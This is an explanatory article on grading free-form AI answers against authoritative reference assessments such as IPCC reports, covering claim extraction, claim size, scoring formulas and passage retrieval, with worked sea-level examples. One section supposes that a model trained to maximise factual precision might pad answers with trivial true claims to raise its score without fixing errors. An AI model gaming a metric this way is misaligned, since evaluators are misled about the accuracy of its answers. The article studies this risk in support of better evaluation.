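# Checking free-form AI answers against authoritative reference assessments

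## What is being checked, and against what?

Language models such as ChatGPT answer most questions in their own words, so researchers who want to know how often those answers are right need something to compare them with. On some subjects, experts have jointly reviewed the evidence and published what they agree on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, does this in its reports, and panels of doctors do it in clinical guidelines. A program can split a model's answer into separate statements, find the passages in such a document that are relevant to each one, and judge whether they support it. The program can make mistakes at each step, and it doesn't check for some kinds of faults.

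Multiple-choice exams are the older way to test what a model knows. The question writer supplies the options and decides in advance which one is right, so grading only requires comparing one letter with another. A free-form answer, written in the model's own sentences, requires most of the judgement after the model has responded, because nobody can list every acceptable wording beforehand. A single answer may combine true statements, false statements and advice, and it can mislead through what it omits or how sure it sounds. However, a model can choose the right letter on a multiple-choice exam by luck or elimination, and people don't usually provide options when they ask questions.

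When asked "How much will the sea rise by 2100?", a model might answer, "Sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100, because warming expands seawater and melts ice. Scientists are certain of this, and coastal cities should prepare."

The finding to compare it with is paragraph B.5.3 of the *Summary for Policymakers* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, which opens the physical-science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021. They consider it virtually certain that the sea will keep rising through the century. How far it rises depends on emissions, so they give a likely range for each of four scenarios, or assumed paths of future emissions.

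| Emissions scenario | Likely rise by 2100, from the 1995–2014 level | The same range, from the 1900 level |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.44–0.71 m |
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.48–0.78 m |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.60–0.92 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.79–1.17 m |

(The right-hand column adds 0.158 m, the rise between 1900 and 1995–2014 that the authors use for their own graph.) They have medium confidence in these ranges. They also say they can't exclude a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions, because ice-sheet behaviour is deeply uncertain, but they have low confidence in that figure. "Likely" and "medium confidence" are calibrated language, terms that the IPCC has given fixed meanings.

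Whether "about 1 metre" is right depends on emissions and the baseline year. Under very high emissions, it is at the top of the likely range, or near the middle if the rise is measured from 1900. Under very low emissions, it is almost twice the top of the range. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, summarised the same projections as close to a metre for high emissions and half a metre if countries stick to the Paris Agreement. The model's answer gives the metre but leaves out the emissions scenario. B.5.3 contains only amounts, so the model's explanation of why the sea rises has to be checked against a different passage, and no finding about sea level can settle whether cities should prepare.

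### How a reference assessment comes about

A reference assessment is a document in which appointed experts weigh the evidence on a subject and state agreed findings. For an IPCC report, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's bureau selects authors from the nominees. According to the *Preface* to the IPCC's physical-science volume, the team consisted of 198 lead authors and 36 review editors, and 615 other scientists supplied material on request. They worked from more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021, so the volume omits later research.

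Review takes up much of the time. The first draft of this volume, which only experts reviewed, received 23,462 comments, and the second, which went to experts and governments, received 51,387 (IPCC, 2024). Governments then sent another 3,158 on the final draft. The authors had to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC published the drafts, comments and replies along with the finished report. The volume took a little over four years from the first planning meeting to approval.

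That labour makes a document like this a better reference than a web search or a single journal article. Hundreds of people have looked for mistakes and argued over what the evidence shows. The report may still contain errors, but a critic who disputes a sentence can trace the evidence behind it and see what reviewers said about the drafts.

### The summary and the chapters

The physical-science volume has 2,391 pages, and not all of them have the same standing. The Summary for Policymakers takes up 30 pages, the Technical Summary 112, and the chapter on oceans, ice and sea level 152, based on the page numbers in the IPCC citation list.

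Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the scientists who drafted it until they agree on the wording. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". The Technical Summary and the chapters go through "acceptance", in which governments endorse them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line. After acceptance, the authors may change the chapters only to fix minor errors or make them consistent with the summary. A Synthesis Report draws the different volumes together. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, delegates adopt its longer part section by section, roughly a page at a time.

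References in curly brackets connect the layers. Those after B.5.3 lead to sections of chapters 4 and 9 and to a box in the Technical Summary. A reader who follows them to the sea-level chapter learns where the 2 m comes from. According to the caption of that chapter's chart of projections, the likely ranges include only processes that the IPCC can project with medium confidence. Separate, paler bands add the processes it understands less well, using structured expert judgement and models in which ice cliffs collapse into the sea. The Synthesis Report repeats the summary's ranges, still measured from 1995–2014, in the caption of a graph that uses 1900 as its baseline. A careless checker could mistake the difference between the numbers in the graph and the caption for a contradiction.

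It seems sensible for a checker to search every layer of the report and record which one each passage came from. Governments and scientists agreed on the summary's wording, but its 30 pages can't cover much of what people ask. The chapters cover far more, but nobody negotiated their text line by line, and they are hard to search. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, notes that two of the main volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report exceed 2,000 pages and one exceeds 3,000, and that findings outside the summaries and the obvious chapter are difficult to locate. If a chapter and the summary appear to differ, the IPCC's own rule about later changes favours the summary.

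Other fields have similar documents. Members of IPBES, the intergovernmental body for biodiversity, also approve the summary line by line but only accept the chapters. A clinical guideline is usually much shorter. A medical society or health agency convenes a panel, which reviews the trials and issues recommendations, often grading the strength of the evidence. Recommendations are slightly harder to check claims against because they are instructions. "Offer this drug first" does not state how well the drug works, so checking a claim about its effect may require the evidence review behind the guideline.

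A systematic review fits the definition less well, because its authors have often appointed themselves and normally answer one narrow question. Al Khourdajie describes such a review as following a replicable protocol, fixed in advance, for finding and evaluating all the relevant research. Many reviews add a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies statistically. A good review may be the best reference available for its question, though fewer people have endorsed it.

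### Grading by hand, then by program

In 2023 researchers built ChatClimate, a chatbot that gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, access to the text of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. *AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports* compares three versions: GPT-4 alone, a "standalone" version restricted to the IPCC text, and a "hybrid" that could use both that text and what GPT-4 had learned in training. The researchers put 13 questions to each version, and team members, including several IPCC report authors, judged the accuracy of the answers. They rated the hybrid's answers the most accurate overall. When asked whether it was still possible to limit warming to 1.5°C, for example, GPT-4 replied in general terms, while the other two gave the emission cuts needed and the dates.

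The team asked one trick question, whether glaciers in Scotland will melt. Scotland has had no glaciers for about 14,000 years. GPT-4 and the hybrid both accepted the premise, and the hybrid cited a genuine IPCC passage about glaciers losing mass around the world. Only the standalone version replied that it had too little information. The graders could catch the error because they knew that Scotland has no glaciers, a fact that was not in the cited passage.

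The grading was careful, but it covered only thirteen questions, too few to show how a chatbot performs across a subject as wide as climate change. The graders also belonged to the team that had built the system, and the team didn't report how often the graders agreed with one another. Grading thousands of answers, or grading them again whenever a new model comes out, requires a program for at least part of the work.

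The usual program has three steps. Claim extraction splits the answer into statements that can each be true or false by themselves, and drops whatever nobody could check. Retrieval finds the passages of the reference that bear on each claim. The entailment step judges whether a reader who accepts the passage would also accept the claim. The program then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not settled by the reference. In the sea-level answer, extraction might produce the claim that global sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100, retrieval should find B.5.3, and the entailment step has to account for the missing emissions scenario. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same sequence in three earlier tools: FActScore (2023), whose developers used it to check biographies against Wikipedia, and RAGAs and VeriScore (both 2024). Researchers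 in language processing have been testing programs on entailment since the mid-2000s.

### True, supported or properly cited

The hybrid's answer about Scotland came with a real citation and was still false. It is easy to run together three questions about a claim:

- Is it true?
- Does the reference support it?
- Does the source that the answer itself cites support it?

The kind of program just described can answer the second question, with some errors, but people often read its verdicts as answers to the first.

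Attribution is whether an identified source backs a statement, which is separate from whether the statement is true. A measurement from 2025 may be correct, but a report that stops at January 2021 can't support it. An answer that puts the rise in sea level between 1901 and 2018 at 0.20 m agrees with paragraph A.1.7 of the Summary for Policymakers, but its citation is wrong if the footnote leads to a paper on Arctic sea ice. Another answer may accurately cite a newspaper article that predicts a three-metre rise by 2100, even though that claim goes well beyond anything in B.5.3.

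Thulke and colleagues checked the claims of ClimateGPT, a fairly small model trained on climate texts, against two sets of evidence to measure how much the results can differ. They used 334 open-ended prompts. Before the model answered, a search tool gave it passages from a store of climate documents that included IPCC reports. The model was supposed to write from these passages, though they aren't quite citations. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the claims from each answer, about 21 on average, and check them twice, first against the passages ClimateGPT had received and then against evidence the search tool found for each claim in the whole store.

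Only 30% of ClimateGPT's claims were supported by the passages it was given, while 61% were supported by the whole store. When the researchers gave it no passages, the store still supported 59% of its claims, so the model was evidently writing mostly from what it had learned in training. Llama 3.1 Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size, did much better, with 67% of claims supported by its passages and 72% by the store. Checking only against the store would have put ClimateGPT 11 points behind Llama and hidden most of the difference in how the two models use their sources.

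The 61% also doesn't measure how much of what ClimateGPT wrote was true. Thulke and colleagues used the store as a stand-in for world knowledge, and they found that several unsupported claims were correct. Either the store lacked the evidence or the search had missed it, so they treat the figure as a lower bound. They also grouped contradicted claims with those for which they found no evidence, so nobody can tell from the remaining 39% how many claims were false.

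## How is an answer broken into claims that can be checked?

The percentages that Thulke and colleagues report for ClimateGPT and Llama are shares of claims, so they depend on how GPT-4o divided each answer. If it had extracted ten broad claims per answer instead of about 21 narrow ones, the percentages could have been quite different even though the answers were the same.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its usual form. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Earlier researchers had often graded whole sentences. But a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't, so a single pass or fail hid a good deal. Min and colleagues split the biographies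 into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and counted how many Wikipedia supported. The result for one answer is its factual precision:

factual precision = facts in the answer that the source supports ÷ all facts in the answer

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines don't count, which helped ChatGPT, since it declined 14% of them. When human annotators graded the answers, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

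Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but climate answers checked against an IPCC report don't. When an answer names no emissions scenario, two careful readers can disagree about whether the report supports "about 1 metre" of sea-level rise. That figure also matters far more to someone planning a sea wall than the fact that ice melts. The IPCC also repeats its main findings on purpose.

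### From sentences to claims

The sea-level answer read, "Sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100, because warming expands seawater and melts ice. Scientists are certain of this, and coastal cities should prepare." An extractor first has to find the parts that state facts. FActScore skips this step because it checks biographies, where almost everything is a fact. Answers to open questions also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that likens betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No source could support or contradict that comparison, so a tool that extracts it as a claim penalizes the model for using a figure of speech.

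VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each one describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore leaves out advice, fiction and opinion, so it would not extract "coastal cities should prepare". The number of claims depends heavily on the kind of text. VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 in its short stories.

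Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those from SAFE, another 2024 tool, which reuses FActScore's extraction prompt. SAFE's lists included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Asked to pick the list with the most checkable and the least uncheckable content, three raters chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

After selection, the extractor has to work out what each sentence means. VeriScore gives the model the original question, along with up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can replace "he" or "it" with a name. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system developed at Microsoft Research that has a separate stage for ambiguity. Some ambiguity concerns what a word refers to, as in "They will update the policy next year", and some comes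 from grammar. If AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", it may have done both at each company or one at each. The model must judge whether readers who had seen the question and the surrounding sentences would probably agree on one reading. If they wouldn't, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any of the three models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried.

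"Scientists are certain of this" is a good test of claim extraction when it follows a prediction that sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100. The IPCC calls it virtually certain that the sea will go on rising but has only medium confidence in its ranges for the amount, so it supports the sentence only if "this" means the rise and not the figure of 1 metre. Most readers would probably take "this" to cover the whole prediction, so a sensible extractor would write "Scientists are certain that sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100."

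The next step is to split the answer into separate claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the physics Nobel in 1921. The program splits the sentence at "and", which produces a second claim beginning with "He", and then replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. It also checks that every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one claim, since losing a single date can reverse a verdict. That check alone would have missed the unclear pronoun, because Einstein's name was still in the first claim.

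An extractor can lose connecting words just as easily. If it reduces the explanation in the sea-level answer to "warming melts ice", it drops "because" and loses the claim that melting ice raises the sea. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the model lists any relations of cause, time, comparison or negation before it splits a sentence, so that the claims can keep them.

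Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. This involves more than replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but it omits the podcast and its subject. A checker who finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI might then call the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

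Decontextualisation can't supply information that the answer never contained. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" gives no period, and Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may not flag it, because none of its words has two meanings. The sea-level answer likewise omits the emissions scenario. The extractor should not add "under very high emissions", because that would correct the answer before anyone had graded it.

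Finally, the program removes duplicates. Tran and colleagues turn each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two claims as duplicates when the similarity between their lists reaches 0.92 on a scale where identical claims score 1. This catches paraphrases but is less suited to claims that partly contain one another, such as the four that SAFE took from one phrase: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world.

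### Testing the extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests of whether a set of claims is any good:

- **Entailment:** if the answer is true, the claims must be true too. An extractor fails when it invents or distorts something.
- **Coverage:** the claims should capture everything checkable in the answer and nothing else. (This concerns how much of the answer reaches the checker. An answer that omits half of what it should say can still pass.)
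- **Decontextualisation:** adding the missing context to a claim shouldn't change the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the answer allows, and a checker searches for evidence on both versions and compares the outcomes.

The coverage test breaks sentences into elements. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements, that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes, and one uncheckable element, that the flag is iconic. An extractor that writes "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" has correctly identified the sentence as factual but missed both checkable elements, because it left out the numbers.

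The tests covered 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them. The DnD extractor in the table splits and decontextualises in one step.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
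| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore leaves out nearly all the uncheckable material, but it also loses 44% of the checkable elements. SAFE and DnD keep more of the checkable elements but also let in more uncheckable material. Claimify has the best balance, mostly because of its selection stage. Without that stage, a combined measure of coverage fell from 83.7% to 54.4%. These results call for some caution because Claimify's developers also designed the tests, though they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand.

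The last column shows that about one claim in five fails the context test whichever extractor wrote it, and the extractors differ by barely two points. Most of the failed claims get a different verdict once the missing context is added. The rest get the same verdict, but from evidence about something else, as when a checker confirms that one Miller is an architect using evidence about a different Miller.

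### How large should a claim be?

FActScore recommends splitting an answer until each claim contains one piece of information, but nobody has a clear rule for when to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban," which splits naturally into a claim about each state. Either claim could be split again, for example into "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists."

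Small claims show where an error is. PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023, but he became one in November 2020. A checker that treats the citizenship and the date as separate claims passes the first and fails the second. A single claim combining them would fail entirely and get the same score as if Teixeira had never become a citizen.

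However, small claims can lose the conditions that make them accurate. "Under very high emissions, sea level could rise by 1 metre by 2100" is a fair statement of an IPCC finding, but "sea level could rise by 1 metre" is not, because it omits the emissions scenario and the date. Some sentences can't be split at all, because the fact they state is the connection between their parts. Song and colleagues cite the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

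The choice has a direct effect on the score, as the sea-level answer shows. With the two causes kept together, it contains three checkable claims:

1. Sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100.
2. Sea level will rise because warming expands seawater and melts ice.
3. Scientists are certain that sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100.

Suppose a strict checker rejects the claim of a one-metre rise because it names no emissions scenario. The IPCC supports the claim about causes but not the claim of certainty, so factual precision is one in three claims. Another extractor might reasonably split the causes into two claims, expanding seawater and melting ice, and a third might also separate the fact that the sea will rise from the amount.

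| How the extractor splits the answer | Supported claims | Checkable claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes in one claim | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| One claim for each cause | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| One claim for each cause, and "sea level will rise by 2100" separate from the metre | 3 | 5 | 60% |

The answer and the verdict on the metre are the same in every row.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, found that real tools produce differences of this size. They studied how splitting and decontextualising interfere with each other, since splitting takes information out of a claim and decontextualising puts some back. In their example, an answer wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. Splitting yields "He was a director", which is true. Decontextualising turns that into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director",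 which is false because of words added only to explain who "he" is. DnDScore gives the checker both versions, the short one to judge and the long one as background.

Wanner and colleagues scored one fixed set of biographies, written by 12 language models, with nine combinations of methods for splitting, adding context and checking. The average score ranged from 33.0%, for plain splitting with no added context, to 61.5%, for splitting after adding context and checking with DnDScore. That range is almost as wide as the gap between InstructGPT's and PerplexityAI's scores in Min and colleagues' study.

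Part of the increase comes from repetition. If the program adds context before it splits, "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" can come out of two different sentences and count twice. A filter called CORE, which keeps only distinct and informative claims, cut the highest-scoring combination from about 45 claims per biography to 24, but the score fell only from 61.5% to 59.2%. So repetition accounts for little of the spread. The rest probably comes from true claims that the checker rejected when it couldn't identify their subject, and from claims it wrongly accepted. The averages don't show how much each contributes.

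### Partial credit and whole sentences

Two methods from August 2026 are meant to avoid using one size for every claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the conditions attached to a claim but marks each of them separately. The paper's example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." TriQua stores a core statement of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The checker receives the core and qualifiers together and marks which parts are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, one unit in three is marked wrong instead of the whole claim.

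On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already graded, TriQua's scores were closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the average error was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points when Liu and colleagues made it pass or fail each claim as a whole, and to 8.5 points when they let repeated units count more than once. These differences are modest, and the comparison somewhat favours methods that count small units, because the human scores are themselves shares of atomic facts.

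Partial credit can also give a wrong answer too high a score. Suppose an answer says that under very high emissions the sea will rise by 3 metres by 2100. If the checker marks only "3 metres" as wrong, the scenario and the date still count as correct, and a badly wrong projection gets two thirds of the marks.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with whole sentences and splits only the complicated ones. After removing uncheckable sentences and replacing pronouns, the program lists the things each sentence mentions and links any two that the sentence explicitly connects. If the links connect all the items, and no two items are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If any link is contradicted, the whole sentence counts as contradicted. If the evidence doesn't settle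 a link, the program writes a fuller claim around it and searches again.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,020 human-checked sentences from 380 long answers. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, SAFE checked 94 claims per answer, VeriScore checked 34, and ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences. Every claim needs its own verdict and usually its own search, so the number of claims affects the cost as well as the score.

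The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of a tool's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. On sentences that both tools had covered, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference too small to show which is better. ElementCheck did better when the tools also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from unsettled ones, scoring 57.1% against 51.8%. Compared with DnDScore, ElementCheck did about equally well on the simpler task (68.8% to 68.7%) and worse on the harder one (51.1% to 54.1%). Judging every sentence whole, without examining the complicated ones more closely, gave 64.7%, compared with 71.3% for the full method. The main advantage of starting from sentences is therefore that it requires far fewer checks for similar accuracy.

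The evidence against splitting is stronger when a claim is short and the right passage is already at hand. Liu and colleagues tested this on claims supplied with their evidence. With the largest Qwen model, checking each claim whole scored 86.2% on F1, a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, against 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, its lead over TriQua grew to about four points. Splitting gives the program more chances to make a mistake, and wrongly rejecting one fragment means rejecting the whole claim. The test involved no searching, though, and narrow claims may still help a program find the right passage in a 2,391-page volume.

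Magomere and colleagues compared extractors by how well a checker performed with their claims across six sets of sentences and answers. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, and the checker's F1 was 65.5%. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and an F1 of 69.8%. Magomere and colleagues' own extractor, which they trained partly on whether the checker reached the right verdict, produced 8.1 claims and an F1 of 71.8%. DyDecomp, a system trained to decide whether to split a text, produced 1.7 claims and an F1 of 65.9%. With DyDecomp, the checker recognised 94% of the supported long Copilot answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, presumably because a few false statements are easy to overlook among many true ones. DyDecomp ran with different models from the others, so claim size may not be the only reason.

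Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, also found that claims generally work better than sentences, but for a different task. They estimate a statement's reliability without a reference, by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the statement recurs.

For answers checked against a reference assessment, medium-sized claims seem best. A figure should stay in the same claim as its scenario, date and stated confidence, because the experts agreed on the combination. Causes that the reference discusses separately can be separate claims.

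### Comparing scores, and padding them

One tool may score an answer at 60% factual precision while another scores an equally good answer at 50%, as the sea-level table shows. Anyone comparing two models should therefore run both models' answers through the same extractor, with the same prompt and underlying model. Even then, writing style affects the score. A model that writes "melting ice" makes one claim, while a model that lists Greenland, Antarctica and mountain glaciers makes three, and three easily supported claims raise precision more than one does.

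A model can raise its score in the same way without correcting anything. If an answer has *n* checkable claims, *s* of them supported, then adding *k* easy true claims changes its precision from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*), which is higher unless every claim was already supported. Suppose the sea-level answer, with its causes counted as one claim, also said that Greenland has an ice sheet, that Antarctica has one and that the sea has risen since 1900. Its precision would double from one in three to four in six. With seven such additions it would reach 80%, even though the answer would still contain the unsupported figure of a metre and the false claim of certainty.

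A model trained to maximise factual precision might well learn to pad its answers with repetitive or trivial claims, and some extractors add such claims themselves. Magomere and colleagues had people judge the claims that FActScore's prompt produces and found that almost every set contained overlapping claims. The sets also included trivial entries such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date."

Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and such facts counted against the score. This mattered most for PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results. About one in six of its facts was irrelevant. But this rule wouldn't penalize claims about Greenland's ice sheet added to an answer about sea level, because they are relevant. Removing duplicates wouldn't filter them out either, because the added claims are all different.

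Precision also rewards saying very little, since "The sea will rise" scores 100%. Song and colleagues therefore combine precision with a measure of length, which is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the median number of claims that models write for a given kind of question. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which stays low if either is low. This penalises short answers, but it also increases the reward for padding until the answer reaches *K* supported claims. If *K* is 10, the original sea-level answer scores 0.15, and adding the three extra facts raises its score to 0.50.

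Weighting claims by importance would address the problem directly, but someone would have to set the weights for every question. An easier precaution is to publish the number of unsupported claims next to the percentage. In the example, that number stays at two however much the model adds about ice sheets, although a model can reduce it by writing less.

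## How does the checker find the passage that bears on a claim?

Once the extractor has produced the claim "Sea level will rise by about 1 metre by 2100", the checker has to find paragraph B.5.3 in a volume of 2,391 pages. Reading the whole volume for every claim would be slow and expensive, so a search program picks out a few passages and the judge model is given only those. If the search misses B.5.3, the verdict depends on the passages it found instead.

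### Preparing the report

Before a program can search for passages, someone has to divide the text into them. In *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2021) cut IPCC reports and research abstracts into 123,000 passages of 100 words each. Passages of equal length are easy to produce, but the cuts can fall anywhere. A cut in the middle of B.5.3 could separate the range for very high emissions from its baseline period, or the likely ranges from the warning that a rise approaching 2 m can't be excluded.

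*AI-Driven Verification of Climate-Related Claims* (Mullinor, 2024), a final-year project at the University of Edinburgh, used single sentences as passages. Mullinor's program copied the Sixth Assessment Report from the IPCC's website, spelled out some abbreviations, dropped sentences of fewer than seven words and stored the remaining 16,004 with their numbered section titles. Mullinor puts the report at around 7,500 pages, or about two stored sentences per page, so much of the text is probably missing from the collection.

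The program also removed figures, tables and references to other chapters. A checker needs them to check claims about sea level, because a chart caption qualifies the likely ranges and cross-references point to the evidence for B.5.3. A table cell containing "0.63–1.01" can't be interpreted without the headings that give the scenario and baseline, and a footnote may define a term used throughout a page.

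For an IPCC report, it seems best to keep each numbered finding whole and divide the chapters by paragraph. Each passage should carry its heading, footnotes and any caption or column headings it depends on. It also needs a record of its volume, page and layer.

### Searching by words

The usual word-based method is BM25, which gives a passage points for every word it shares with the claim. Rare words earn more points than common ones, and long passages earn less for each match. For each word in the claim, the program calculates

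points = rarity × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

and adds up the results. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length. The settings *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. Mullinor set them to 1.5 and 0.75. Rarity is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word.

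In a collection of 16,004 sentences, a word that occurs in ten of them has a rarity of 7.3, and one that occurs in 4,000 has a rarity of 1.4. With Mullinor's settings, a second occurrence in a sentence of average length raises a word's points by 43%, and a third adds less. A single occurrence earns about 31% fewer points in a sentence twice the average length than in an average one.

The sea-level claim shares "sea", "level", "rise" and "2100" with B.5.3. But the claim uses "metre" where the IPCC writes "m", and BM25 treats these as different words unless the program converts one to the other. Preparing the text can also remove useful information. *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026* (Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy, 2026) describes a program that deletes very common words and all digits, punctuation and other symbols before running BM25. It would reduce the claim to "sea level rise metre", so the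 search couldn't use the amount or the year.

### Searching by meaning

A vector search can match a claim to a passage that uses different words. It relies on an encoder, a model trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The program encodes the report's passages once and stores the vectors. It then encodes each new claim and looks for the passages with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This should match "The ocean will be a metre higher by the end of the century" to B.5.3, even though they share few words.

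Mullinor compared BM25 with nine encoders on 50 claims from CLIMATE-FEVER, a collection of real claims about climate change from the internet. Each method returned three sentences per claim, and Mullinor marked by hand whether each sentence gave enough information to support or refute the claim. BM25 found at least one such sentence for 38% of the claims, and the best encoder did so for 78%. The weakest encoder reached only 44%, but three others weren't significantly worse than the best. Adding the BM25 and encoder scores didn't help.

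The winning encoder found evidence for only 64% of a second set of 50 claims. That set is evidently too small to give a precise figure, and the report had no answer for some of the claims.

### Reranking the results

An encoder processes the claim and the passage separately, so it can easily miss a small difference that changes the meaning, such as "very low" instead of "very high" emissions. A reranker is a model that processes the two together and scores how relevant the passage is to the claim. Scoring a whole collection this way would take too long, so the reranker scores only a shortlist from a faster search.

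Ehrhart and colleagues built their system, ClimateSense, this way for ClimateCheck 2026, a competition in which several teams worked on the same data. The organisers, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, gave the teams claims written in the style of social media posts and 394,269 abstracts of scientific papers (*ClimateCheck 2026*, 2026). For each claim, a system had to find the five most relevant abstracts and classify each as supporting the claim, refuting it or containing too little information to decide.

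ClimateSense first uses BM25 to select 5,000 abstracts. Five rerankers then score them independently, and each keeps its best 500. To combine the five lists, ClimateSense gives an abstract 1 ÷ (6 + its rank) points for each list it appears on. This favours abstracts that several rerankers select. For example, an abstract that ranks tenth on all five lists gets 0.31 points, while one that ranks first on two lists and is missing from the others gets 0.29. Finally, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, judges the abstracts, with instructions to answer "not enough information" when it is unsure.

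ClimateSense performed best of the 2026 entries. Its top five search results for each claim contained 44% of the abstracts that people had marked as supporting or refuting it, compared with 40% for the organisers' system. Even a perfect search couldn't have fitted them all into the top five, because the claims had about six such abstracts each on average. The judge model's labels had an F1 score of 74%, compared with 68% for the organisers' system.

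Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search left out. No system found any of the marked evidence for a claim that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had adjusted past temperatures to look colder. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the abstracts used different words from the claim, since every team began with BM25. Ehrhart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system and suggest adding a vector search. Mullinor started with a vector search, but reranking its top 30 sentences raised the share of claims with evidence only from 64% to 68%, a difference of two claims out of 50 that could easily be chance.

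### Right words, wrong passage

Some passages share almost all of a claim's words but describe a different situation. Suppose an answer says that under very high emissions, the sea will probably be 1.1 metres above its 1995–2014 level by 2100. The IPCC's likely range is 0.63–1.01 m, which doesn't support the claim. The range is 0.79–1.17 m when measured from 1900, so a checker that finds this figure instead could wrongly pass the claim. It could make the same mistake with a projection of 1.1 m for a single coast where the land is sinking.

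If the checker used the range for very low emissions, 0.28–0.55 m, it would rightly reject the claim, but it would also reject a claim of 0.8 m, which is well within the correct range.

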